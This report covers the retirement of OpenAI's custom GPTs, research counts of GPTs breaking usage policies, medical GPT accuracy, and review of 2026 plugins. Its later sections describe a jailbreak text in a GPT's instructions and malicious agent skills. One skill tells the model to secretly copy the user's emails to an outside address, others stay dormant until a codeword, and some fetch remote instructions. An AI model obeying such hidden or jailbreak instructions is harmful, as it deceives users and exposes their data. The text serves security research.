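OpenAI restricted personal accounts first. By 18 August 2026, its help pages stated that people on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans could no longer create or publish new GPTs, as a builder noted in *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response*. Existing GPTs still worked, and builders with a suitable subscription could still edit them. Members of Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces could still make new ones if their workspace allowed it.

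On 11 September OpenAI announced that it planned to retire custom GPTs altogether. For the affected Enterprise workspaces, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) list 22 September for the start of migration to plugins, 26 October for the end of GPT creation, and 11 December for standard retirement. Pickaxe, which sells a rival tool for building assistants, lists earlier dates of 17 September for migration and 25 September for the end of creation. OpenAI therefore seems to have given workspaces an extra month to create GPTs without changing the retirement date.

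GPT creation ended on 26 October as planned, except in FedRAMP workspaces, which follow a US government security programme for cloud services. Those workspaces also have a later retirement date, 11 February 2027. In late October OpenAI gave the same date for workspaces with an approved deferral. *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet* (Januschewsky, 2026), a German-language guide based on a December reading of OpenAI's FAQ, gives 28 February 2027 for deferred Enterprise workspaces. OpenAI may have moved the date again, so the notice in the workspace itself is the more reliable source for administrators.

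The dates are less clear for everyone else. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* confirms that the change affects every ChatGPT plan, but it gives detailed dates only for Enterprise. Edu workspaces have to follow their own notices. Januschewsky and Blanco (2026), in *Retiro de GPT personalizados*, treat 11 December as the general date. After that, links to retired GPTs will no longer open.

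If someone in an affected Enterprise workspace built a public GPT, that GPT follows the workspace's schedule, even for users with personal accounts. Those users may therefore lose an assistant because of a deadline that OpenAI sent to its builder's employer.

Blanco also warns that a coincidence of timing could cause confusion, because OpenAI is due to shut down several older models in its API on 11 December, including the original GPT-5 and o3. Migrating a GPT won't fix a company's own software that still calls one of those models.

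### What migration keeps and drops

A builder starts the migration from the list of their own GPTs, where OpenAI has added an option to turn each one into a plugin. In a managed workspace, an administrator can do this too. The table below combines Januschewsky's and Pickaxe's accounts.

| Part of the GPT | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Instructions | They become a skill in the plugin |
| Knowledge files | They move to the plugin |
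| Connected apps | They move to the plugin |
| Actions | The builder has to rebuild them |
| The builder's choice of model | It doesn't move |
| Sharing settings | They don't move, and the plugin starts out private |
| Changes the builder hasn't published | They don't move |

The maths teacher's homework tutor would migrate fairly well, since it consists of instructions and files. She should finish editing it and publish any recent changes first, because OpenAI copies the last published version and the original becomes read-only after the migration. Her pupils can still use the original until the retirement date. She then has to test the plugin, since the same instructions may not work the same way in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation.

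The travel company would have a harder time, because its hotel search is an action. Until it built a replacement, its assistant would have instructions for finding hotels but no way to search for them. Few GPTs have this problem, since only 2.6% of the popular ones that Zhang and colleagues examined used an outside service of this kind, although those were probably among the ones that took the most work to build.

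The loss of sharing settings affects far more people. According to OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, a builder could keep a GPT private, share it with particular people or a workspace, share it by link, or publish it in the store. None of these settings carry over to the plugin. The teacher can probably reach her pupils and tell them about the plugin, but the builder of a popular public GPT can't read its conversations and probably has no list of its users, so many of them may never hear of the replacement. OpenAI warns that people who can use a public GPT won't necessarily have access to the plugin that replaces it.

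Some GPTs will have no replacement because nobody maintains them. Workspaces partly address this by passing a departing owner's GPTs to a workspace owner, who can migrate them or give them to someone else. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* adds that only a workspace owner can retrieve the full list needed to migrate GPTs in bulk. Public GPTs on personal accounts have no such fallback. Three-quarters of GPTs in 2024 had never been updated, so a large share of the catalogue will probably disappear.

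Builders complained about much of this on OpenAI's community forum in October and November 2026. The longest discussion, about who would still have access after migration, had more than 100 replies by mid-November. Others objected to losing control over how their assistants behaved. Some had trouble getting a plugin through submission, or couldn't correct one that OpenAI had rejected. These complaints come from people with a problem to report, so they don't show how often migration fails.

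OpenAI had faced a similar argument when it began to replace the 2023 plugins with GPTs. Gizmodo quoted developers who thought the plugins were better and hoped OpenAI would keep them. Anyone who built a 2023 plugin, turned it into a GPT with actions, and now wants to stay in ChatGPT has to rebuild it for the second time in less than three years.

### Why OpenAI is ending custom GPTs

OpenAI has given only a brief public explanation. Its help pages describe plugins as combining reusable instructions, reference files and connected apps, so that a builder's guidance is available alongside the tools and information a task needs. This is a reason to offer plugins, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI has to remove GPTs, which could already combine all three.

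Other explanations are inference. One is that too few people used the store to justify its upkeep. The 2024 figures on unused and neglected GPTs support this explanation, but they are old, and Zhang and colleagues found that use was still growing after the creation of new GPTs had slowed. OpenAI hasn't published figures that would settle the question.

OpenAI may also have had a financial motive. *Custom GPTs Are Dead. Here's What Replaces Them* reports that OpenAI planned to charge for workspace agents by credits from 6 May 2026, which would give it a reason to move businesses away from GPTs. But OpenAI's migration tool turns GPTs into plugins, not workspace agents, so the credit charges can't fully explain the move.

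Control may also have been a reason. Administrators can allow or block each plugin for particular roles in an organisation, while their settings for apps and actions in GPTs apply to the whole workspace. OpenAI's rules on what a tool may ask for are also stricter for plugins than they were for actions.

The simplest explanation for the end of GPTs is that they duplicated other OpenAI products. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running GPTs, workspace agents and plugins side by side, and all three let someone package instructions and tools for other people to use. Each needed its own editor, sharing settings and administrator controls. Plugins could do most of what GPTs did, and OpenAI had stopped individuals from making new GPTs before it announced the end of the product.

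## The rules for shared GPTs and how often they were broken

OpenAI let almost anyone list a GPT in its store, provided the GPT followed the company's usage policies. It rewrote those policies on 10 January 2024, the day the store opened, and added rules for people who built GPTs for others. One team of researchers later found that about one in 370 GPTs broke the policies, and another found that more than half did, largely because the teams were counting different things.

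### The January 2024 rules and their successors

The Decoder's *OpenAI struggles to keep virtual romance in check* quotes the best-known rule, which banned GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship or performing regulated activities". Quartz noted, in a story reposted as *Romancing the Code*, that it wasn't clear which activities counted as regulated. OpenAI also kept GPTs out of the store if they had profanity in their names or promoted graphic violence, according to BOOM's *OpenAI Rules Breached*.

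A longer list of rules applied to all shared GPTs. Bai (2024) summarises it in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, written for a project that tracks changes to companies' terms. Builders could not use other people's content without authorisation, mislead users about a GPT's purpose, or aim a GPT at children under 13. The rules also barred impersonating a person or organisation without consent or a legal right, and the software firm Lunar AI (2024) reused that wording in its own terms. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rules prohibited some forms of legal and medical advice. *GPTracker* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists bans on targeted campaign material and on chatbots that campaign or lobby.

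The table compares these rules with the current text in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November 2026.

| Subject | January 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic companions | No GPTs dedicated to them | No rule on companions for adults |
| Impersonation | Only with consent or a legal right | Banned, along with confusing use of someone's likeness without consent |
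| Politics | No campaigning or lobbying | No campaigning, lobbying or election interference |
| Regulated advice | No GPTs dedicated to regulated activities, and limits on legal and medical advice | No tools giving others tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved |
| Minors | No GPTs aimed at children under 13 | Detailed bans covering everyone under 18, such as sexual role play and promoting unhealthy dieting |
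| Copyright | No third-party content without permission | No attempts to infringe intellectual property |
| Academic dishonesty | Banned | Banned |

OpenAI merged its separate lists of rules into one set for all its products on 29 October 2025. The usage policies no longer include the romance rule, but OpenAI can still restrict companions through its guidelines for plugins. The rule on professional advice now depends on who is involved, so a clinic whose doctors supervise a medical assistant has a better case than a hobbyist using the same instructions. Neither may imply that the AI itself holds a licence.

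The current policies also forbid "unsolicited safety testing". OpenAI has an obvious reason to stop strangers from attacking its systems, but most of what the public knows about rule-breaking in the store comes from researchers who tested GPTs without being invited.

### Companion bots and copyright complaints

Within two days of the store's opening, reporters had found GPTs with names such as "Korean Girlfriend" and "Virtual Sweetheart". DailyAI's *The ChatGPT store sees proliferation of prohibited AI "girlfriends"* (2024) reported that there were boyfriends too, and described the girlfriends as seeming mostly benign in conversation. A market for such chatbots already existed. Quartz cited the analytics firm data.ai, which classed seven of 30 AI chatbot apps downloaded in the United States in 2023 as friends, girlfriends or other companions.

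OpenAI had not answered Quartz's request for comment when the story appeared. Its stated policy was to find violations through automated systems, human review and user reports. Any of these methods should easily have caught a GPT called "Korean Girlfriend", but Rodriguez and colleagues still found such GPTs when they searched the store for "girlfriend" during their study.

Copyright violations are harder to spot. WIRED reported in 2024 that the store was triggering copyright complaints, and Shen and colleagues cite that report among several early accounts of rule-breaking. A builder who uploads a textbook doesn't have to mention it in the GPT's description, so a reviewer who reads only the listing will miss it. In a study of leaked files, the same team found infringing PDFs only because they downloaded them.

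### What a count can measure

If a GPT's description promises essays that no AI detector will catch, it breaks the rule on academic dishonesty whether or not anyone has used the GPT. If a researcher asks for an essay and gets one, that is evidence of what the GPT will produce, but a GPT with a description that breaks no rule might have written the same essay. Neither finding establishes that anyone was harmed. That would require a student to hand in the essay and someone to suffer as a result, perhaps the student who learned nothing or a classmate who lost a prize.

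Researchers can read listings and send test messages, but they can't read other people's conversations, and none of the studies below followed users to see what happened to them. Conversation counts give a rough idea of how many people a bad GPT could have affected, but not how many it harmed.

### Listings that advertised a forbidden purpose

Shen and colleagues made the largest count, collecting 755,297 GPTs over 16 rounds. Every two weeks from 26 March to 23 October 2024, their software searched the official store for each of the 10,000 most common English words and saved the listings it found.

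The researchers sorted OpenAI's rules into 11 types of violation. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, read each GPT's name, description and conversation starters and gave it a risk score from 0 to 1 for each type, averaged over three runs. Two of the researchers labelled 459 GPTs by hand to choose a cut-off, and 0.70 matched their labels best. At that cut-off, 74% of the GPTs the model flagged had broken the rules.

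The cut-off left 3,166 GPTs, and the same two researchers read all of them. They kept a GPT only if both judged it a violation, which left 2,051 GPTs from 1,634 builders. The human check was necessary because the model sometimes mistook GPTs designed to prevent misuse, such as scam detectors, for violations. These made up 26 of a sample of 120 false alarms, and another 22 involved games or fiction.

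The researchers then tested the 1,314 confirmed GPTs that had conversation starters, using the builders' starters as the test messages. The last column of the table gives the share of starters that the GPTs answered when they used no tools.

| Type of violation | GPTs | Common subjects in the listings | Starters answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 710 | Hacking, getting round bans | 77% |
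| Fraud | 544 | Evading AI detectors | 59% |
| Economic harm | 338 | Sports betting | 77% |
| Pornography | 174 | Adult content | 78% |
| Physical harm | 156 | Weapons and war | 73% |
| Malware | 148 | Malicious code | 84% |
| Hate speech | 123 | Insults | 46% |
| Privacy violation | 50 | Collecting personal details | 58% |
| Political lobbying | 26 | Campaigns | 82% |
| Government decisions | 8 | Immigration law | 94% |

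The column's total of 2,277 counts some GPTs more than once because they broke more than one rule. The researchers found no GPTs in the eleventh category, child sexual abuse material.

GPTs that advertised hate speech refused or failed to answer more than half of their own suggested questions. The model's safety training evidently still restrained many GPTs whose builders wanted them to break the rules. A high answer rate doesn't necessarily mean that a GPT broke the rules, since its builder can include harmless questions among the suggestions. The eight GPTs under "government decisions" answered nearly everything, but several seem to have been about immigration law, and explaining the law to a migrant is very different from deciding an asylum claim.

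The total of 2,051 is 0.27% of the collection, and it is probably too low. The researchers left out medical, legal and financial advice because they found OpenAI's guidance on these subjects increasingly obscure. They also had no categories for romance or copyright, and their English search words would have missed many GPTs in other languages. When they checked 120 random GPTs that the model had passed, they found no violations. That is reassuring about the model, but the sample is too small to rule out thousands of missed violations. If 2.5% of the passed GPTs had broken a rule, a sample of 120 would have had about a 5% chance of containing none, and 2.5% of the collection is almost 19,000 GPTs.

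Su and colleagues had earlier reviewed 1,000 GPTs by hand and found a somewhat higher rate of violations. Eight of the GPTs (0.8%) broke the rules, including a political one called "Anti-Communist GPT". The sample was chosen to cover many kinds of GPT rather than at random, so the true rate could be different.

Use of these GPTs was uneven, as it was across the store. The most popular GPT that broke the rules rewrote AI-generated text to get past detectors. It had about 300,000 conversations and ranked 18th in the store's writing category. Based on the averages that Shen and colleagues report, all 2,051 offending GPTs together had about 740,000 conversations, so this one accounted for roughly 40%. Of the builders, 92% had made only one offending GPT, but one made 97 in four hours on the day after the store opened, all for evading AI detectors.

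On 11 September 2024, the researchers reported 1,804 of the GPTs to OpenAI. Two weeks later, 1,316 of them (73%) were gone, the largest wave of removals in the data. Many had been available for months with their purpose stated openly in their listings. The researchers reported the other 247 on 12 November. At least five builders made a new GPT after losing an old one, and one of them dropped the word "jailbroken" from the name.

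#### Builders with something to hide

A dishonest builder can write an innocent-looking listing, so the researchers also checked the websites that builders had linked to their GPTs. They used VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of more than 90 security vendors, and treated a site as malicious if at least four vendors did. They found 50 malicious sites, which were linked to 446 GPTs. Vendors had labelled 33 of these as phishing sites, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or money.

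One builder made 21 GPTs on subjects such as quantum computing and cryptocurrency. The descriptions promised free registration and high profits and directed users to a link beside the builder's name. VirusTotal did not flag the linked site, which redirected visitors to a phishing site. OpenAI could have discovered this by following the link.

Another builder had 80 GPTs, with ordinary titles such as logo design, and a linked site that vendors had flagged for malware. Users had started about 139,000 conversations with GPTs connected to that site, but nobody knows how many users clicked the link or whether their computers were infected.

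### Replies that broke the rules

Rodriguez and colleagues tested what GPTs actually did rather than relying on their stated purpose. They searched the store for words connected with three rules, such as "girlfriend" for romance, "homework" for academic dishonesty, and "hacking" for privacy. They found 821 GPTs and successfully tested 782 of them.

For each GPT, GPT-4o read the title and description and wrote five direct requests for something forbidden. The software sent these to the GPT through ChatGPT's website, and GPT-4o then judged the replies against a detailed version of OpenAI's rule. If c(q) is 1 when the reply to request q follows the rule and 0 when it doesn't, the GPT's overall result is:

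C = c(q₁) × c(q₂) × c(q₃) × c(q₄) × c(q₅)

A GPT fails if even one of its replies breaks a rule. By this standard, 459 of the 782 GPTs (58.7%) failed. The failure rate was 98.0% among romantic GPTs, about two-thirds among academic ones, and 7.4% among cybersecurity ones.

The strict standard measures whether a GPT can produce forbidden content, but not how often it does. If every reply had the same independent chance of breaking a rule, a 16% chance would be enough for 58.7% of GPTs to fail at least once in five attempts. The maths teacher's homework tutor would probably have turned up in the search for "homework", and one complete solution would have made it a violator, even if it had given only hints in the other four replies.

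The automated judge seems to have been reliable on direct requests, agreeing with a human annotator on 39 of 40 replies, though that is a small sample. The researchers had also planned to disguise some requests as fiction or role play, but they left these out of the main test because people couldn't agree on how to judge the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement among three annotators was 0.83 for direct requests and 0.13 for disguised ones. The researchers consider 58.7% a lower bound for the GPTs they tested, because a determined user could try harder. It isn't an estimate for the whole store, since they searched where they expected problems.

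A bigger difficulty is whether the replies broke OpenAI's rules. OpenAI banned GPTs *dedicated* to romantic companionship. The researchers' version of the rule also counted affectionate language and romantic role play, so a relationship adviser that went along with a romantic request could fail just as a GPT that called itself a girlfriend could. One of the most widely used academic GPTs, advertised as a tool for searching and summarising documents, failed because it wrote a university essay when asked, though whether that is dishonest depends on what the user does with the essay.

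The cybersecurity GPTs had a related problem with context. One gave technical guidance on monitoring tools when the request mentioned network administration, but refused when the request said that the people being watched hadn't consented. When the researchers didn't mention consent, it helped again. Refusing only when a user admits to spying offers little protection, although a GPT that refused every request of this kind would be useless to network administrators.

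The researchers emailed their evidence to OpenAI. Five days later OpenAI expressed interest and asked them to report each GPT through a public form, which they considered unfeasible for hundreds of GPTs. After two weeks, seven of the GPTs had disappeared, including a simulated romantic partner and one that gave sexual guidance to teenagers. Many more GPTs were removed after the *GPTracker* report, which may be partly because of the kind of evidence. A moderator can confirm that a listing is forbidden by reading it, but has to make a judgement about a reply.

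The test cost $10.06 in model fees, or just over a cent per GPT. The researchers broke OpenAI's terms of service by using software to operate the website, because OpenAI offered no approved way to test GPTs automatically.

### Medical GPTs

Medicine is a useful case because mistakes can be dangerous and users often can't recognise them. For *Do No Harm?* (2026), Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood searched the store in January 2026 with 171 medical keywords and removed irrelevant results by hand, which left 6,233 medical GPTs. They tested 1,500 of these: the 1,000 with the most conversations, 250 from the middle of the ranking and 250 from the bottom.

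#### How accurate they were

The researchers were looking for hallucinations, which are statements that sound confident but are false or invented. They took a diagnostic question from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and put it to each GPT five times. They scored the replies in four ways.

The most informative score came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, which graded each reply from 0 to 1 for factual accuracy, completeness, consistency with the question, reliable citations and sound reasoning. The average was 0.92, but 25% of the most popular GPTs scored below 0.8, as did 22% of the middle group and 30% of the least popular. People who checked the scores for 300 GPTs agreed with them at least 90% of the time.

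The other three scores say less about accuracy. Two of them measure how closely a reply matches the text of the question, so a short, correct diagnosis could do badly. The third, semantic entropy, is meant to measure how uncertain the model was:

SE = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to each piece of text in its reply. The researchers also say they worked without these probabilities, as ordinary users must, so it is unclear how they calculated this score.

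Even the Gemini score appears to rest on a single clinical scenario, which may have had little to do with a given GPT's speciality. Five GPTs scored zero because they refused to give medical advice. A patient might have found the refusals unhelpful, but they weren't hallucinations, and OpenAI's rules arguably required them.

Popularity did not predict accuracy. Among the 1,000 most popular GPTs, the correlation between the Gemini score and the number of conversations was −0.03, and the correlations with positive and negative reviews were just as weak. Over 90% of all medical GPTs had no ratings. Users therefore couldn't have identified the inaccurate ones from the information in the store, and their feedback wouldn't have helped OpenAI find them either.

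#### How many broke the rules

Ogundoyin and colleagues used Gemini to score the name, description and conversation starters in each GPT's listing for four kinds of violation: medical consultations, health scams, privacy violations and illegal activity. They classed 49.8% of the 1,500 GPTs as violators. The rate was highest among the most popular GPTs (54.3%) and lowest among the least popular (33.6%).

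This is more than 180 times the rate in the *GPTracker* study, which also used listings. The main reason is probably that Shen's team left out the rule on medical advice, which any GPT that offers a diagnosis is likely to break. A name such as "Instant Diagnosis AI", one of the researchers' examples, could be enough to raise the score.

The researchers separated violators from the rest using k-means clustering, which divides scores into a chosen number of groups so that the scores within each group are close together. They chose two groups, and the boundary fell at 0.45. But the technique would have produced two groups whether or not half the GPTs had broken a rule. Human reviewers agreed with about nine in ten of the classifications, but they were applying the researchers' reading of OpenAI's policy, and OpenAI might read it more leniently. The figure of 49.8% is good evidence that about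 half of these GPTs presented themselves as a source of medical consultation or something worse, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would have removed them.

#### Who made them, and where the data went

A few builders produced a large share of the medical GPTs. One had published 690, or 11% of the total, and the top 20 had published 1,620 between them. One builder probably could not have checked that many assistants carefully, and the store gave users no way to find out whether that builder had any medical training.

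Only 170 of the 6,233 GPTs had actions, and 73 of these (43%) had an accessible privacy policy. For 62 of the other 97, the researchers seem to have found no outside web domain at all. The remaining 35 had broken links, disabled services, addresses that didn't work, or links that led to a company's general website. Of the 108 GPTs with a domain, 68% had a policy that users could open. Yan's team had found working policies for about five in six of the domains that popular GPTs used. Medical GPTs did worse than popular ones even when those without a domain were excluded, although their users are more likely to type in something sensitive.

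The researchers could extract the text of 38 of the policies that opened, and nearly 70% of those scored below 0.45 for compliance. The policies often left out how the service shared data and what rights users had.

A few builders were again responsible for many of the violations. About 80% of the builders in this group seem to have had just one noncompliant GPT, but one had 35 and another had 10. If the group is the 97 GPTs without an accessible policy, as the context suggests, these two builders made almost half of them, and OpenAI could have fixed much of the problem by contacting them. The noncompliant GPTs averaged 984 conversations each, and the most popular had more than 25,000.

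### How much a custom GPT adds

A custom GPT's reply that breaks the rules may have little to do with the builder if ordinary ChatGPT would have given the same reply. To check this, Rodriguez and colleagues sent the same requests to ChatGPT without customisation, and were able to repeat 688 of the 782 sets of five requests.

| Result for each set of requests | Compared with GPT-4 | Compared with GPT-4o |
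|---|---|---|
| Both broke a rule | 348 | 348 |
| Neither broke a rule | 292 | 290 |
| Only the custom GPT broke a rule | 34 | 34 |
| Only plain ChatGPT broke a rule | 14 | 16 |

The custom GPTs failed on 382 sets, or 55.5%, and plain ChatGPT with GPT-4 failed on 362, or 52.6%. Customisation therefore added about three percentage points to the failure rate. Plain ChatGPT would also write the essay, and no rule prohibited it from being a romantic companion.

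Other evidence points to a larger effect. In the 2025 security tests by Ogundoyin's team, most custom GPTs wrote a phishing email that none of the uncustomised models would write. An average across romance, homework and hacking could hide a large difference on one kind of request, and the two teams may have tested different versions of the models. Still, the results are hard to reconcile. Shen and colleagues describe one case in which the builder clearly made the difference. A GPT explained how to cross a border illegally, while GPT-4o refused to answer the same question. The GPT's instructions contained a well-known text that tells the model to act as a character without restrictions.

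Builders can also add things that plain ChatGPT doesn't have. Some of the romantic GPTs that Rodriguez and colleagues tested kept up a persona throughout and included links to outside companion services, which never appeared in plain ChatGPT's replies. One GPT in Shen and colleagues' data used an action to fetch listings from a Japanese adult video site, including for users in countries that the site blocks. GPTs that called outside services answered every test question about illegal activity and pornography, but only 49 conversations across all categories involved such calls, too few to support a general conclusion.

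The medical study doesn't show whether builders' instructions and files made ChatGPT's medical answers better, worse or no different, because the researchers didn't put their question to plain ChatGPT. They compared the GPTs with ten open-source medical models, which averaged 0.46 on the Gemini score against the GPTs' 0.92. But those models date from 2022 to 2024, and the gap may reflect the newer and larger models that GPTs run on. Builders did give the GPTs names and descriptions that could persuade patients to trust their answers.

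The source of a violation affects who can fix it. Of the 382 sets of requests on which custom GPTs failed, plain GPT-4 also failed on 348. A builder can do little about those failures beyond adding instructions that the model may not follow, while OpenAI could reduce them across the store by changing the model. Someone has to find and take down a phishing link beside a builder's name or a listing that promises a girlfriend, because better training won't remove them.

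## How a platform checks assistants before listing them

A platform that checks assistants before listing them can keep some phishing links and forbidden listings from reaching users. OpenAI said little about how it checked GPTs, but it has published detailed steps for the 2026 plugins.

### The review of GPTs

OpenAI made builders verify a name or a website, and in January 2024 it promised that both people and automated systems would review GPTs. It doesn't seem to have published how many GPTs it rejected, how often a person reviewed one, what the automated checks looked for, or whether edited GPTs were reviewed again. Outsiders can therefore judge the review only by the GPTs it let through, including some named for purposes that OpenAI prohibited.

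Verification helps a platform trace the person behind an assistant, but it reveals little about that person's intentions, because a fraudster can prove ownership of a website too. Some GPT builders had linked to sites that security vendors flagged for phishing or malware, so a platform also has to check what is on the site.

OpenAI later set up a review to check the quality and safety of apps submitted by verified developers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT App Store*. Some developers found the process slow and hard to understand. In OpenAI's *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, a forum thread from spring 2026, one developer asked whether to expect a wait of 60 to 90 days, and OpenAI acknowledged the frustration. Another reported rejections too general to act on. In another thread, *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer who had applied around December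 said the app was rejected months later over tool labels and a mismatched developer name. These few complaints don't establish a typical wait. The current process shows developers many problems before they submit, which should prevent some of these difficulties.

### The steps for a 2026 plugin

Suppose the travel company has rebuilt its hotel search as an MCP server and wants to list it as a plugin. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes what the company has to do.

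A company first verifies its identity, as a business or an individual. The directory then shows the verified name, even if the company uses a different one in its own files. This makes it harder to pose as a well-known hotel chain.

The company then uploads a ZIP file containing the plugin's name, description, links and skills, along with the address of its server. Automated checks look for problems in the listing. Public links have to work and belong to the same publisher, a rule that would have caught many of the broken and borrowed privacy policies in GPT actions. The company can't submit the plugin until a separate scan of the skills finishes successfully. OpenAI's *Plugin submission errors* says that errors block a submission but warnings don't. To fix either, the company has to correct its files and upload them again.

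Next, the company proves that it controls the server's domain by publishing a code from OpenAI at a particular address there. OpenAI's software then connects to the server and scans the tools it offers, including their descriptions, inputs and labels. The company must list each operation as a separate tool. OpenAI forbids general-purpose tools that could run operations its reviewers never saw.

For the review, the company supplies five tests in which the plugin should act and three in which it shouldn't. Each of the five includes a user's message, the tools ChatGPT should call, and the expected result. One message might ask for a hotel in Lisbon under €150 a night. Another might ask for a hotel in a town where the company has none, to check that the plugin doesn't invent one. One of the other three tests might ask the plugin to cancel a stranger's booking. The company also provides a video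 and a test account with sample data. Reviewers must be able to sign in to the account without a code sent to a phone.

The developer writes all eight tests, so the tests are better at revealing a plugin that doesn't work than one with hidden behavior. If a plugin misbehaved at random in 1% of conversations, eight tests would have only about an 8% chance of revealing it. A dishonest developer would also choose tests that the plugin was sure to pass. Reviewers can try other messages, but OpenAI says only that it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews".

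The review team applies rules on the plugin's content as well as on data and tool labels. The description must match what the plugin does and can't include instructions for the model to prefer it over rivals. The rules also apply to hidden or encoded instructions, and the plugin must be suitable for users as young as 13. If the team rejects the plugin, the company can correct and resubmit it, or appeal by replying to the email. If the team approves it, the company decides when to publish.

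The maths teacher's homework tutor would face fewer checks because it has no server. She would still have to verify her identity, pass the skill scan and submit the plugin for review, but she wouldn't need the domain proof, the tool scan, the eight tests or the video. She couldn't add a server to the same plugin later, so she couldn't use this route to avoid the stricter checks. OpenAI holds plugins in the public directory to a higher standard, so she wouldn't need the public review if she only wanted to share the tutor within her school's workspace.

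### Daily scans and held updates

A plugin may change after it passes review, so OpenAI scans each published plugin's server every day. The developer can usually request an extra scan after making a change. The next step depends on what has changed.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The listing or a skill | The developer uploads a new package for checks and review |
| A new tool | It stays unavailable until OpenAI approves it |
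| A tool's description, inputs or labels | The change goes live if it passes; otherwise ChatGPT keeps using the approved version |
| A removed tool | It disappears after the next scan |
| The server's address | The developer has to contact OpenAI's support staff |
| The code behind an unchanged tool | The tool's description gives the scan no change to detect |

OpenAI judges each tool separately, so a problem with the company's new cancellation tool needn't delay an improvement to its hotel search. If the company thinks the scan is wrong, it can appeal to the review team, which considers all the changes held after that scan as a group. Automatic updates pause during the appeal. The company can withdraw the appeal if it would rather fix the problem and scan again.

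The last row of the table shows the main weakness. The travel company runs the server, so it could start selling records of users' searches without changing the tool's description. Holding an update doesn't stop the server's new code from running either. ChatGPT keeps calling the server using the old description, so OpenAI tells developers to keep their servers compatible with it.

### The "OpenAI Verified" badge

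Every public plugin comes from a developer with a verified identity, but only some have an "OpenAI Verified" badge. OpenAI gives the badge to plugins from selected developers after reviewing them for quality, reliability and usefulness. These criteria don't include privacy or security, and OpenAI warns organisations that the badge doesn't replace their own privacy, security or vendor review. The travel company's plugin could be reliable and useful even if the company kept a record of a user's dialysis for years.

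A user could reasonably mistake "verified" for "safe". A missing badge could also mislead people, because OpenAI chooses which developers take part and may not have considered a good plugin. The help page doesn't explain how OpenAI chooses them or whether it reviews a plugin again after a major change. School administrators who see the badge would still have to find out what happens to pupils' data.

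### Why written instructions are hard to check

OpenAI reviewed the 2023 plugins before listing them, and they were easier to review than skills are. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that each plugin came with a formal description of the requests it could make, and it couldn't make any others. A skill consists mainly of instructions in ordinary prose, which can direct the model to do anything its tools allow. The open format for skills doesn't require a binding list of what a skill will access, so reviewers have no such list to compare with its behaviour.

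The harmful part of a skill may be a written instruction rather than code. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill that told the model to copy every message to an outside address and not tell the user. In the malicious skills studied, 84.2% of the problems were in the file of written instructions. A scanner that searches only for dangerous code would miss these problems, but one that flags every request for secrecy would also flag harmless skills, such as a quiz that tells the model not to reveal the answers.

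An instruction's effect also depends on the conversation. A hotel skill could give fair recommendations to families but push one expensive chain whenever someone mentions a business trip. A reviewer who tested only family holidays would see nothing wrong. Liu, Chen and colleagues found two skills that stayed inactive until they received a particular codeword.

Even a careful review may become outdated, because some skills fetch code or instructions from elsewhere each time they run, which lets the author change what a skill does without editing it. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, found that 2.9% of the skills on one marketplace, ClawHub, fetched content this way, as did 21% of those they had confirmed as malicious. Skills can also do this without bad intent. A skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents,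 regularly downloaded its own updates, so whoever ran the site could have sent malicious instructions to its 1.5 million users.

A stranger can sometimes take over a listed skill. Several marketplaces link to skills on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, instead of keeping copies. If a developer changes their GitHub username, someone else may be able to claim the old one and put a different skill at the same address. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found 121 skills exposed in this way through seven abandoned projects. OpenAI's process avoids this risk because developers upload a copy of each skill.

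Skills that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together, for example if one reads a file of passwords and another sends data to a website. *Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of unmodified skills, nearly all of which passed security checks individually. When the request helped to connect the skills, the pairs caused harm in 28% of trials with one model and 10% with another. OpenAI forbids a tool from telling the model to call another plugin, but a user may install two plugins and ask for a task that needs both.

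### What researchers found in open marketplaces

Open marketplaces let researchers examine skills in bulk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the skill format in October 2025, and other companies' products have since adopted it, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Many of these skills run on a user's own computer with the user's full permissions. Li and colleagues note that the major community marketplaces didn't require a security review. Results from these marketplaces therefore indicate what people publish when there are few checks, and they aren't estimates for OpenAI's directory.

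Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the broadest count in *Agent Skills in the Wild*. They collected skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and looked for vulnerabilities, by which they meant deliberate attacks, careless code, or patterns that could be risky even if nobody meant harm. A skill could count because it stole passwords, or because it installed other software without specifying a version. Security-testing tools often counted too, since they have to do dangerous-looking things. Checked against 200 skills that people had labelled by hand, the automated method found 82.5% of the vulnerable ones, and 86.7% of those it flagged were vulnerable.

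Yi Liu also worked on the second study of these two marketplaces, which looked only for malicious skills. In January 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills and used pattern matching and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspicious ones. They ran each one in a sealed environment, with fake passwords as bait, and recorded what it did. Two researchers examined the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious. One publisher had made 85 of them, each impersonating a different brand. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

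Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at the security company Snyk scanned every skill that ClawHub had hosted by early February 2026 for critical problems, then separately examined flagged skills by hand to find malicious ones. They didn't have time to examine all the flagged skills.

Holzbauer and colleagues compared the security scanners that three marketplaces used on their own listings, and then checked some of the alarms themselves.

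| Researchers | What they examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
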